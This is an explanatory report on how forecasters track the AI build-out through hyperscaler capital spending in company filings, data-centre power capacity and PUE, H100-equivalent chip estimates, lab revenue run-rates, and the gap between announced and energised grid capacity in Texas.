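# Tracking the AI Build-out: Capital Spending, Data-Centre Power and Lab Revenue as Indicators

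## What do these trackers measure, and why do AI forecasters use them?

The AI build-out is the construction, since about 2023, of data centres full of chips specialised for training and running AI models. No official record of it exists. *Information is Power* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls on the US Congress to make data centres report their electricity use, because researchers must currently reconstruct it from inadequate data. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), notes that there is no complete public list of even the sites' locations. Forecasters of AI progress therefore rely on three data series that outsiders can assemble: the capital expenditure (capex) of the largest technology companies, which is their spending on long-lived assets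 such as buildings, servers and chips; the power capacity of data centres; and the revenue of the leading AI labs, above all OpenAI and Anthropic.

Capital spending, data-centre power and lab revenue are all growing fast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counted over $210 billion of capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet (Google), Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year before. In a 2026 overview of 99 AI data centres, the research nonprofit Epoch AI put their combined capacity at 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

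### Why compute and revenue matter to a forecast

AI developers need computing capacity, or compute, to run experiments, to train models and then to serve those models to users. The number of AI chips in the world and its growth rate therefore limit how much of each the field can do, which is the reason Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives for counting them. Take a forecaster who expects training runs to keep growing. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run in two years' time could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The leading sites of mid-2024 had held 100,000. Whether such a run can happen on schedule depends partly on buildings that are already visible from orbit. (Only partly: better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and none of the three series measures that.)

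Revenue is a rough gauge of usefulness, since customers are paying for what the models can do today. It is ambiguous because it rises both when models improve and when more people adopt existing ones, and You and Bye think the future growth rate depends a good deal on which of the two is driving revenue. Some forecasters tie revenue to capability directly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for example, has proposed a model that relates AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research.

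Revenue also helps pay for the next round of chips, which are used to build better models that bring in more revenue. This loop has become more important as the largest companies run down their own cash. Fitzgerald found that the four companies' combined free cash flow (what remains of operating cash after capex) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, and was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter. This fall does not yet mean that the build-out is slowing. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists among its research, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute at the frontier.

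### Who runs the trackers

Epoch AI publishes free databases of data centres, chip sales and AI company revenue, along with its methods. Its main donor, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gave $22.7 million for general support in October 2026 and, in March, $2.74 million for the data-centre tracker, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Epoch AI also does contract work for AI labs and investors, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the hedge fund Bridgewater, and keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It therefore has some stake in the industry it measures, but anyone can redo its calculations because its methods are public.

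Charles Fitzgerald, a consultant and start-up investor, publishes the capex scoreboard on his website, Platformonomics. Each quarter he adds up the capex figures in company filings and posts the totals for free.

SemiAnalysis sells the *Datacenter Industry Model*, an Excel workbook that tracks more than 5,000 sites and includes forecasts to 2032. Hyperscalers (the largest cloud and platform companies), chip and equipment makers, and investors buy it to plan supply chains and pick stocks. It is more detailed than any free source, but non-subscribers cannot check most of its numbers.

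Exponential View, a newsletter founded by the technologist and investor Azeem Azhar, estimates how much customers worldwide spend on generative AI. All of these trackers rely on the filings that securities law requires listed companies to produce at their own expense.

### From megawatts to chips

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine uses energy. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts; just over 1 GW could supply a city the size of San Diego. Energy used over time is measured in watt-hours and is easy to confuse with power. A data centre's capacity is the maximum power it can draw, and Epoch AI puts the average draw at 60–80% of capacity.

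A data centre's power can mean either IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, or facility power, the peak draw of the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. Facility power divided by IT power gives the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Where there is no better evidence, Epoch AI's methodology sets this ratio at 1.2 if a hyperscaler runs the site and at 1.4 if another company does. The 99 sites above have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. If one tracker reports IT power and another reports facility power for the same site, the second figure will be 20–40% higher even when both are correct.

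Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be useful, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for one Nvidia H100, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e.

We can estimate how many chips a site holds from its power. For example, a site might have 140 MW of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.4. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to cover the server's other components, and a further factor of 1.14 covers the rest of the computing equipment.

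- IT power: 140 MW ÷ 1.4 = 100 MW
- Power per chip: 700 W × 1.82 × 1.14 ≈ 1,450 W
- Chips: 100 MW ÷ 1,450 W ≈ 69,000, or 69,000 H100e

If the owner is a hyperscaler with a peak PUE of 1.2, the same grid connection can power about 80,000 chips. Epoch AI's standard cost is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the equipment and buildings for the 100 MW would cost $3.8 billion, about two thirds of it for servers and networking.

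Newer chips do more operations per watt, so the conversion from power to compute changes every year. Since mid-2024, the record for a single site has doubled about every ten months in IT power and about every seven months in computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who watches only gigawatts will therefore underestimate the growth in compute. H100e is also incomplete, because it is based on specification sheets and ignores memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, on an index that includes both, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

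### The path of a dollar

If Alphabet decides to spend one more dollar on AI infrastructure, the first visible sign is usually its guidance, the spending forecast that large companies publish and revise through the year. Fitzgerald added up the four companies' guidance for 2026 at more than $640 billion in January (with an estimate for Microsoft) and at $720–740 billion in October. Guidance therefore gives up to a year's notice of spending, but the 2026 total rose by roughly an eighth in nine months. Some commitments reach further ahead. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, although its multi-year agreements cover inventory and energy as well as equipment.

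Next, Alphabet spends the dollar. Going by the split the company gave for the third quarter of 2026, about 65 cents go to servers and networking equipment and 35 cents to data centres. Filings reveal this roughly a month after the quarter ends: Fitzgerald's count for July to September came out on 30 October, so the news was between one and four months old. The count is cleaner for some companies than for others. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), the scoreboard's edition of a year earlier, described capex at Google, Meta and Microsoft as overwhelmingly for data centres, whereas Amazon's also buys warehouses and robots. (What exactly counts as capex also varies from one company to the next.)

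The 65 cents pay for chips, which Epoch AI counts when they are delivered. It estimates deliveries from chip vendors' revenue, prices and press reports, and it can do so quickly. By 4 November 2026, it had estimated that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100e. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Some of the chips counted may have been delivered but not yet installed.

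Meanwhile, the 35 cents pay for a building, whose construction outsiders can follow for longer than any other stage. Satellite images show cleared land, then roofs, then rows of cooling units and backup generators. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. SemiAnalysis starts tracking sites even earlier, using land purchases and zoning records. It is harder to see in satellite images when a site is energised, meaning that it has live power available, so SemiAnalysis looks for this in utility filings and in power data obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Announced power is often much higher than the power available. FAS compared images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, with the companies' public statements and found inconsistencies at both. The FAS author had worked on Epoch AI's data-centre project, so this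 test of the method is not fully independent.

The chips then have to start running, which outsiders cannot observe directly. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts running about one quarter after it is sold, and sometimes uses thermal images from drones to judge whether a site is operating. Its site database covered an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The tracked sites are therefore a sample of the build-out, weighted towards large and American sites.

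Once the chips are running, Alphabet may use them for its own models or rent them to a lab. Renting is the step the public sees least. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from several companies at once, and which tenant uses which building is often secret. SemiAnalysis sells estimates of which tenants use each building in each quarter.

Finally, customers pay the lab. OpenAI and Anthropic have been private companies for most of their history, with no duty to publish accounts, so the usual evidence of their revenue is a press report of the run-rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. On 27 August 2026, You and Bye put OpenAI's run-rate at over $40 billion and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion by the end of July. These reports appear within weeks, but the two companies use different accounting rules.

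Some of the customer's money then goes back up the chain. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* illustrates this with Cursor, a coding tool built on other companies' models. When a customer pays Cursor $100, about $60 goes to a lab, which passes about $30 of that to a cloud company. Adding up all three companies' sales gives $190 of "AI revenue" from $100 of demand. Exponential View removes this double counting, so its worldwide total is smaller than the sum of the companies' own figures.

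### Stocks, flows and early signals

Capex, chip sales and revenue are flows, measured per quarter or per year. Live power and the number of chips in existence are stocks, measured at a single moment. A flow adds to a stock, and retirements reduce it.

When sales of AI chips grow quickly, recent sales account for most of the computing power ever sold. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales multiply by *g* every year, the share of all compute ever sold that dates from the last *n* years is 1 − 1/*gⁿ*. For *g* = 2.5, that gives 60% for the last year and 84% for the last two. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, but this does little harm for now because most of the computing power is so recent. If sales stopped growing, old chips would make up a larger share of the total and retirements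 would begin to matter.

Comparing two flows of money from the same quarter can mislead. In *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, the economist Brad DeLong compares the $30 billion that customers paid for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026 with the $81.6 billion that went to Nvidia and the $15 billion that went to other chip designers. He does not claim to know whether the spending will pay off, and the gap alone cannot settle the question. This is because most of those chips would have entered service in the following quarter, under Epoch AI's assumption of a one-quarter lag, and Alphabet expects servers to last six years. The $30 billion came from chips bought earlier, when the world was buying far fewer.

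Economists call a series a leading indicator if it moves before what they want to predict and a lagging indicator if it moves after, so the label depends on the target. Capital spending leads compute in operation by a few months for servers and by up to two years for buildings. Revenue lags the release of the models that generate it, since people have to adopt a model before they pay much for it, but it leads the next round of budgets.

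Each series also has a reporting lag, the delay before its figures are published, which is separate from how early the series moves. Capex leads compute even though companies file their figures a month after the quarter ends. The earliest signals are usually the least reliable, because companies change their plans. For example, Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, and in October 2026 it cut its spending guidance from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

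## How is a capital-spending series built from company filings?

A capital-spending series begins with one line of a company's cash flow statement, usually "purchases of property and equipment". Companies listed in the United States publish this statement every quarter in an earnings release and again in Form 10-Q, the unaudited report they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) gives Alphabet's figure for July to September 2026 as $51,355 million.

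The income statement doesn't show how much a company spent on new assets in a quarter, because accounting rules spread the cost of a server or a building over the years of its use. Alphabet charged $8.4 billion of depreciation on property and equipment in the quarter, about a sixth of the $51.4 billion it spent on new assets. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion, so its free cash flow was negative. It could still earn $26.2 billion because most of the new spending had not yet been charged as depreciation.

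Other spending on data centres appears elsewhere in the filing. A finance lease is a long lease that accounting rules treat much like a purchase. The company may pay no cash at the start, so the leased building appears in a note to the accounts, and the later repayments appear under financing. A company's investment in a joint venture can appear under another heading. Anyone building a series has to decide which of these items to add to the first line, and companies have made different choices in the capex figures they announce.

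### The row for July to September 2026

The companies themselves announced three of the four figures. Alphabet's is in the line above. Meta reported $34.91 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, gave $45.2 billion, according to 陆's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. For Amazon, Platformonomics gives $78.73 billion, which is higher than Amazon's own measure because it includes finance leases.

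| Company | Jul–Sep 2025 ($bn) | Jul–Sep 2026 ($bn) | Growth | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 36.07 | 78.73 | 118% | Purchases and new finance leases |
| Alphabet | 23.95 | 51.36 | 114% | Cash purchases only |
| Meta | 19.37 | 34.91 | 80% | Cash purchases and repayments of principal on finance leases |
| Microsoft | 34.9 | 45.2 | 30% | Assets received, paid for or not, and new finance leases |
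| Total | 114.3 | 210.2 | 84% | |

Amazon accounts for $43 billion of the $96 billion increase, and Microsoft for only $10 billion. The growth rate for the group therefore depends heavily on how a tracker treats Amazon, which has the least AI-specific capex of the four.

### Cash purchases or finance leases?

Suppose Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet each signed a ten-year finance lease on a $10 billion data centre. Microsoft would count the full $10 billion as capital spending in the quarter when the lease began. Meta would count only the principal it repaid, about $250 million a quarter if the repayments were even. Alphabet's figure would not change.

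Microsoft reported capex of $34.9 billion for July to September 2025 but paid $19.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. Another $11.1 billion was finance leases, mainly for large data-centre sites, as Platformonomics recorded from the earnings call. The remaining $4.4 billion is due to timing, since Microsoft counts equipment when it arrives and may pay for it in another quarter.

A year later the gap had narrowed. Microsoft's cash payments grew faster than its capex, which rose 30%, partly because finance leases made up a smaller share of it, according to the Chinese financial newswire report 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Cash payments must therefore have been above $25 billion. A tracker that used cash alone would show much lower spending by Microsoft than the table does, but faster growth.

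Readers can work out Amazon's cash figure from its releases. Amazon calculates free cash flow using purchases net of proceeds from sales and incentives, so operating cash flow minus free cash flow gives net purchases. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. The previous quarter's release, Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026), gave $161.4 billion and minus $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June. The calculation also requires cash capex for July to September 2025, which CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) put at $34.2 billion.

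- Net purchases, twelve months to September 2026: 168.3 + 42.4 = $210.7 billion
- Net purchases, twelve months to June 2026: 161.4 + 7.6 = $169.0 billion
- Difference between the new quarter and the one that dropped out: $41.7 billion
- July to September 2026: 34.2 + 41.7 = $75.9 billion

This agrees with the $75.9 billion in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's earnings call. The Platformonomics figure is $2.8 billion higher. Finance leases explain the gap, perhaps along with the sale proceeds and incentives that Amazon deducts.

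Using cash figures for Amazon and Microsoft lowers the group's total for the third quarter of 2025 by about 15%, from $114.3 billion to $96.9 billion. A forecaster estimating future computing capacity should include finance leases, because a leased data centre holds as many chips as an owned one. Someone asking how long the companies can fund the build-out from their own earnings would learn more from the cash figures. Growth rates can be calculated from either series, but switching from one to the other partway through would create a jump that doesn't reflect a change in spending.

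### Whose quarters, and which businesses?

Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its release for July to September 2026, *FY27 Q1*, covers the first quarter of fiscal 2027. This doesn't affect a quarterly table, since Microsoft's quarters end on the same dates as the other three companies'. Annual totals are harder to compare, because Microsoft's fiscal 2026 ended in June 2026, six months before the end of Alphabet's. When spending is growing by 84% a year, a six-month shift changes an annual total by about a third.

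Some trackers add Oracle, a software company with a fast-growing cloud business, as a fifth hyperscaler. Oracle's quarters end in August, November, February and May, so anyone compiling the series must either accept a one-month mismatch with the other companies or estimate how Oracle's quarterly spending divides between months. The four-company total is simpler to reproduce, but it will miss any shift of AI spending towards Oracle. A chart should never switch from a four-company total to a five-company total partway through.

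Amazon's capex presents a different problem because it includes spending outside data centres, even on satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). A tracker can instead use the capex that Amazon publishes separately for its cloud unit, Amazon Web Services (AWS). But the latest Platformonomics figures for AWS are inconsistent. Platformonomics puts AWS capex at $51.1 billion, "over 73%" of Amazon's total and 102% more than a year before. Yet $51.1 billion is only 65% of Amazon's $78.73 billion total, and only 81% more than the $28.3 billion in the previous year's edition. A figure of about $57 billion would fit both the stated share and growth, so the error may well be in the dollar amount.

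Counting only AWS instead of all of Amazon reduces the four-company total for the quarter to $183 billion with the lower AWS figure, or $189 billion with the higher one. Growth over the year falls from 84% to 71% or 77%, because Amazon's spending outside AWS grew even faster than the build-out, from about $8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to between $21 billion and $28 billion a year later. A forecaster who took the 84% as growth in AI infrastructure would be including some of that non-AWS spending.

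### What the companies expect to spend

Guidance has the same definition problems as actual spending, and it can also be wrong. The table shows the 2026 guidance collected by Platformonomics alongside spending so far.

| Company ($bn) | January | July | October | Spent, Jan–Sep | Implied, Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 173 (cash) | 47 (cash) |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 132 | 63–73 |
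| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 86 | 49–59 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 | under 120 | over 50 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 | over 515 | 205–225 |

Nearly all the increase had come by the end of July. Amazon raised its plan by $20 billion, and Alphabet raised both ends of its range by the same amount. Meta raised its range in stages. The bottom was $130 billion in July, including principal payments on finance leases (Meta, 2026), and $135 billion in October.

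Microsoft's January figure was an estimate, and it matches one that Platformonomics made in October 2025 for fiscal 2026, which ended in June. In October, Microsoft had said only that its capex would grow faster in fiscal 2026 than the 58% of the year before. If the January column reused that estimate, part of Microsoft's apparent rise from $140 billion to $170 billion comes from moving the twelve-month window forward by half a year. The midpoint of the other three companies' guidance rose 11%, from $505 billion to $560 billion.

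Figures of $190 billion, $175 billion and $170 billion have all circulated for Microsoft's 2026 capex. The last two are Microsoft's own forecasts for the same period, made in July and October. That period must be calendar 2026, since fiscal 2026 was already over and fiscal 2027 would fit only if spending is about to drop. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and, as 陆 reported, expects to spend more than $50 billion in the second, which would leave less than $75 billion of the $170 billion for the last two quarters combined.

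The $190 billion figure does not fit this forecast, because Microsoft would need to spend about $70 billion between October and December to reach it in calendar 2026. The figure is probably an older forecast or one for a different twelve months, and it should stay out of the 2026 column unless a dated company statement supports it.

Implied fourth-quarter spending is the full-year guidance minus spending in the first nine months. For the group, this is $720–740 billion minus $515 billion, or $205–225 billion, which is roughly flat compared with $210 billion in the third quarter. To meet their guidance, Alphabet would have to spend 23–42% more than in the third quarter and Meta 41–69% more, while Amazon would have to spend far less.

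Amazon guides on cash capex, so the comparison should use cash too. Its capex was $128 billion in 2025, of which $89.9 billion came in the first nine months, so it spent about $38 billion in the fourth quarter. Subtracting that from the $210.7 billion for the twelve months to September 2026 gives about $173 billion for the first nine months of 2026. That leaves about $47 billion of the $220 billion for the fourth quarter, 38% less than Amazon spent between July and September.

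Such a fall would be odd at a company that expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Large deliveries may have raised third-quarter spending, but Amazon seems more likely to exceed its approximate target. It did so by a smaller margin in 2025, when it spent $128 billion after forecasting about $125 billion in October. If Amazon spends as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as it did in the third, the four companies' combined spending for the year will be about $750–770 billion.

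Even forecasts for a single quarter can miss noticeably. Microsoft forecast more than $50 billion for July to September 2026 but spent $45.2 billion, about 10% less (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). A year earlier, it forecast over $30 billion and spent $34.9 billion. Because errors this large occur in both directions, a single quarter's surprise is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

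### What capex leaves out

Capex records spending once a company has bought or received something. Contracts can commit the company to much larger sums in later years. Alphabet's $924.4 billion of purchase commitments is 4.6 times the midpoint of its capex guidance for 2026. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, and that Alphabet's commitments stretch past 2031. Electricity and video rights will never become capex, and the rest will arrive over several years. The total is good evidence that Alphabet plans to keep building, but a poor guide to how much it will build in any one year.

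Leases that have not started are also missing. Alphabet had $130.5 billion of these for data centres and energy at the end of September. Its broader figure of $152 billion includes other obligations. Alphabet's capex will still exclude these leases when they begin, because it counts only cash purchases. Microsoft's capex figure would include any that qualified as finance leases.

Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of obligations connected with other companies' data centres and power equipment. It pays only if another party, such as a building's tenant, fails to. These guarantees may help other companies build data centres without Alphabet spending anything, so its capex can understate its part in the build-out. Adding the full $98.5 billion would overstate that part, because in most cases Alphabet may never have to pay.

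A whole data centre can be missing from the series if a company builds it through a joint venture. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion, so its share is $8.2 billion. It will lease the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029. Fitzgerald, writing in October 2026, was unsure whether Meta's share would appear in its capex. A year earlier, Meta's chief financial officer had said, in remarks that Platformonomics reproduced, that once the Louisiana venture existed, Meta would record its contributions as "other investing cash flows" and keep the construction costs out of capex.

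If Meta treats Texas the same way, almost none of the $41 billion will appear as capex while the buildings go up, even though satellite images would show two large building sites. The $41 billion equals about 29% of Meta's planned capex for 2026, though construction will take several years. Any chips that Meta itself buys for the sites would still count as capex.

Alphabet's sales of its own chips create a less obvious gap. Alphabet now sells complete systems built around its TPU chips, and companies record goods made for sale as inventory rather than capex. Rijo found in the accounts that Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026, and the company linked the spending to TPU sales. Alphabet's capex therefore omits some of its spending on AI hardware. That hardware may appear in the buyer's capex one or more quarters later.

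The four-company total also excludes neoclouds, which are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips. When one of the four rents from a neocloud under an ordinary service contract, the rent is a running cost and the neocloud owns the chips. Meta told investors in October 2025 that it would both build its own sites and rent from outside cloud companies. A switch from building to renting would reduce Meta's capex without reducing its computing capacity.

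### How the same dollar gets counted twice

Adding the missing spending to the four-company total can count some of it twice. Suppose a developer borrows $1 billion, builds a data centre and lets it to Microsoft on a finance lease. The developer and Microsoft each report $1 billion of capital spending, so the combined total includes $2 billion for one building. The four-company total avoids this only because it leaves out the developer.

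Including neoclouds can also cause double counting. Microsoft lowered its capex forecast because capacity from other companies was late, which suggests that at least some of this capacity enters Microsoft's capex when it arrives, presumably through finance leases. If the supplier is a neocloud that has also recorded the chips or the building as its own capex, a total covering both companies would include them twice. To avoid this, a tracker would have to subtract the neocloud leases that hyperscalers already count in their capex, but the suppliers are not identified in the headline capex figures.

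Combining figures from different companies can also double-count spending. Nvidia's revenue from a chip is part of the buyer's capex, so adding chip sales to capex counts the chip twice. The same applies to TPU systems if a tracker adds Alphabet's inventory to its customers' capex. Adding cloud bills to capex causes a similar problem. For example, Meta's rent under the AWS agreement that Amazon announced with its third-quarter results helps pay for servers that Amazon has already counted.

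Commitments overlap with guidance, too. Part of Alphabet's $924 billion covers equipment it will receive in the last quarter of 2026, which its guidance of $195–205 billion already includes. Adding the two would mix a stock of signed contracts with a flow of spending. A tracker can publish both in separate columns.

### How much of it is for AI?

None of the four companies reports a line called "AI capex", so outsiders infer AI's share of capex from company descriptions, asset types or growth. The descriptions are vague. Alphabet says the "vast majority" of its third-quarter capex went to technical infrastructure that supports its AI investments. Amazon says its spending rose by $94.8 billion over twelve months primarily because of AI, but this covers only the increase, not its total spending.

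Breakdowns by asset type give firmer numbers. Alphabet reported that 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres. These shares come to at most $33 billion and $18 billion, the amounts if technical infrastructure made up all of its capex. A year earlier, it reported 60% for servers and 40% for data centres and networking equipment. Because networking equipment changed categories, the rise from 60% to 65% does not show that servers took a larger share, and their share may have fallen.

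Microsoft divides its capital spending by how long the assets last. In the third quarter of 2026, about 75% went on short-lived assets, mainly general-purpose processors (CPUs) and the graphics processors used for AI (GPUs), up from about half in the same quarter a year earlier. Short-lived spending nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while long-lived spending fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion. The 30% growth in total spending is therefore a poor measure of how fast Microsoft's spending on chips grew. However, some of the growth in short-lived spending reflects higher prices for memory and storage.

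财联社 interpreted the latest rise in the short-lived share, from about 66% in the previous three quarters to 75%, as Microsoft prioritizing equipment that earns revenue quickly. The late deliveries are a simpler explanation. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than it had forecast. If the whole shortfall was leased buildings and they had arrived on time, the short-lived share would have been about 68%, close to the earlier 66%.

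Short-lived assets include CPUs for ordinary cloud customers and replacements for worn-out servers, so a tracker cannot count them all as AI spending. It cannot exclude all long-lived assets either, because AI chips need buildings. The split between the two shows how fast equipment is arriving relative to construction, but not what the equipment is for.

The growth method takes a period before most of the AI spending as its baseline and attributes the increase since then to AI. According to Platformonomics, the four companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026 equalled 84% of their spending in all of 2024. That quarter's total was $210 billion, so the 2024 average was about $63 billion a quarter. If none of the 2024 spending was for AI and non-AI spending has not grown since, AI accounts for 70% of the $210 billion. Excluding the past year's growth in Amazon's non-AWS spending lowers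 this share to 61–64%. Counting everything except Amazon's non-AWS spending as AI gives an upper limit of 87–90%.

The true share is probably in the upper half of that range, since the companies were already buying large numbers of AI chips in 2024. But AI capex for the quarter could still be anywhere from about $130 billion to $190 billion, a range wide enough to affect comparisons with chip sales or data-centre power. Better accounts would only partly narrow it, because the same machines can do different jobs. Meta, for example, told investors in October 2025 that it could use a very large amount of any spare computing capacity to improve recommendations and advertising in its existing apps.

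## What separates energised power from announced power?

Announced capacity is the power that a company has said a site or deal will have, whatever stage it has reached. Companies usually describe a planned data centre by this figure, and often publish it years before the site can draw that much. Energised capacity is the power that is connected, live and available to the site today, and it can be far smaller. In April 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of that state, was tracking requests for 445.8 GW of large connections but had observed only 5.9 GW of this in operation, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

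### From announcement to use

A site goes through about nine stages before its chips do useful work.

| Stage | Evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Press release or earnings call | The project has no land, customer or power supply |
| Land and permits secured | Deed, lease or option; air, water and building permits | The option lapses, or the state stops issuing permits |
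| Grid connection requested | Application to a utility; entry in the grid operator's queue | Studies find too little grid capacity, or the developer withdraws |
| Contracted | Signed agreement; financial security | A party delivers late, defaults or renegotiates |
| Under construction | Satellite images; building contracts; equipment orders | Equipment arrives late, or the owner pauses or redesigns |
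| Energised | Approval to energise; load on the meter | The halls are still empty |
| Chips installed | Company statements; delivery records | Cooling, networking or testing is unfinished |
| Operational | Customer acceptance; company figures for active power | Faults or grid emergencies interrupt service |
| In use | Metered consumption | Chips sit idle |

The early stages commit a developer to very little. ERCOT (2026) accepts a deed or lease as evidence that a developer controls a site, but it also accepts an option agreement, which lets the developer buy the land without obliging it to. Permits are stronger evidence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes them as among the most reliable sources on future plans, though those plans can change. A state can also stop granting permits. Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* reports that on 14 July 2026, New York paused some environmental permits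 for new hyperscale data centres for up to a year.

A request to connect to the grid starts a series of engineering studies. In Texas, the developer of a large site must submit a dynamic model, which the grid operator, ERCOT, uses to simulate how the site will behave on the grid. By August 2026, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models and found about 18% acceptable at the first attempt. A developer whose model fails must fix it within 24 days or lose its place in the current study.

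Contracted capacity is power that someone has secured by a signed agreement but has not necessarily received. The agreement may be with a utility that will supply the site, a landlord who will lease it or a customer who will rent the computing, and a project can have one of these without the others. For example, Data Center Frontier, citing the parent company's first-quarter results, reports that the utility AEP Texas had contracts for 41 GW of new load through 2030. In April, however, only 31 GW across the whole ERCOT grid, including everything already running, had met the operator's planning requirements. If AEP Texas and ERCOT count load the same way, at least 10 GW of the utility's contracted load had not met those requirements.

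Outsiders can track construction with satellite images, but a finished building may still have no power. Some of the equipment that ERCOT asks developers about takes 18 months or more to arrive, and the utility also has to build its side of the connection.

Large sites in Texas need ERCOT's approval to switch on. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to connect, and ERCOT stopped approving any of 75 MW or more until it had checked them. The pause affected 17 data centres and cryptocurrency mines that had finished every other step and were due to connect by the end of the year. Their combined peak demand is 6,608 MW, but that is counted over five years, so immediate approval would not have added it all at once. ERCOT is due to file the audit results on 10 December.

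Operational capacity is energised capacity with chips installed and available for work. A site can have live power for months before it becomes operational, while crews install equipment and test the cooling and networking. Even then, idle time and maintenance keep the average power draw below capacity.

### One campus, several true figures

Suppose a developer announces a 2 GW campus, to be built in five phases of 400 MW each. It has signed agreements for the first three phases, so 1.2 GW is contracted. The utility has connected the first phase, so 400 MW is energised. The computing equipment running in that phase has a peak draw of 250 MW.

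The first three figures are facility power and the last is IT power. If the peak PUE is 1.25, the campus looks like this on both measures:

| Stage | Facility power (MW) | IT power (MW) | Share of announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2,000 | 1,600 | 100% |
| Contracted | 1,200 | 960 | 60% |
| Energised | 400 | 320 | 20% |
| Running | 313 | 250 | 16% |

Dividing 250 by 2,000 wrongly suggests that 12.5% of the campus is running, because the calculation mixes the two kinds of power. Treating the announced size as current is a larger mistake, which would overstate the campus's present computing capacity more than sixfold. At about 1,450 watts of IT power per H100, the equipment now running could be about 172,000 of those chips, while the finished campus could hold 1.1 million.

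One site can have several different power figures without anyone lying. The developer can advertise a 2 GW campus, the utility can report 1.2 GW under contract, and the tenant can tell its investors about 250 MW. At the usual 60–80% of capacity, the whole site's metered draw would average about 190–250 MW.

The Pecos, Texas, site of Core Scientific, a data-centre company that started in bitcoin mining, is a simpler real example. The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites* reports that 300 MW of the site's possible 600 MW is existing capacity, which ERCOT has conditionally classed as base load. The other 300 MW has conditional status as "studied load", and the company will not know its final power allocation or schedule until ERCOT finishes its study.

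Announced and energised figures can differ even when every phase is complete, because one may count IT power and the other facility power. Epoch AI puts the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW of IT power. With a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, that is about 990–1,150 MW of facility power, so a report using facility power could call Abilene a gigawatt site, while one using IT power could put it well below that.

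### Why announced totals run high

Applying for power costs much less than building a data centre. A developer who needs 500 MW can apply to three utilities and build wherever the connection comes first, which puts 1.5 GW into the queues for a 500 MW project. ERCOT now makes developers disclose "substantially similar" requests, and AEP Texas also asks about overlapping ones. These rules suggest that duplication is a problem, but they don't show how much of the 445.8 GW is duplicated.

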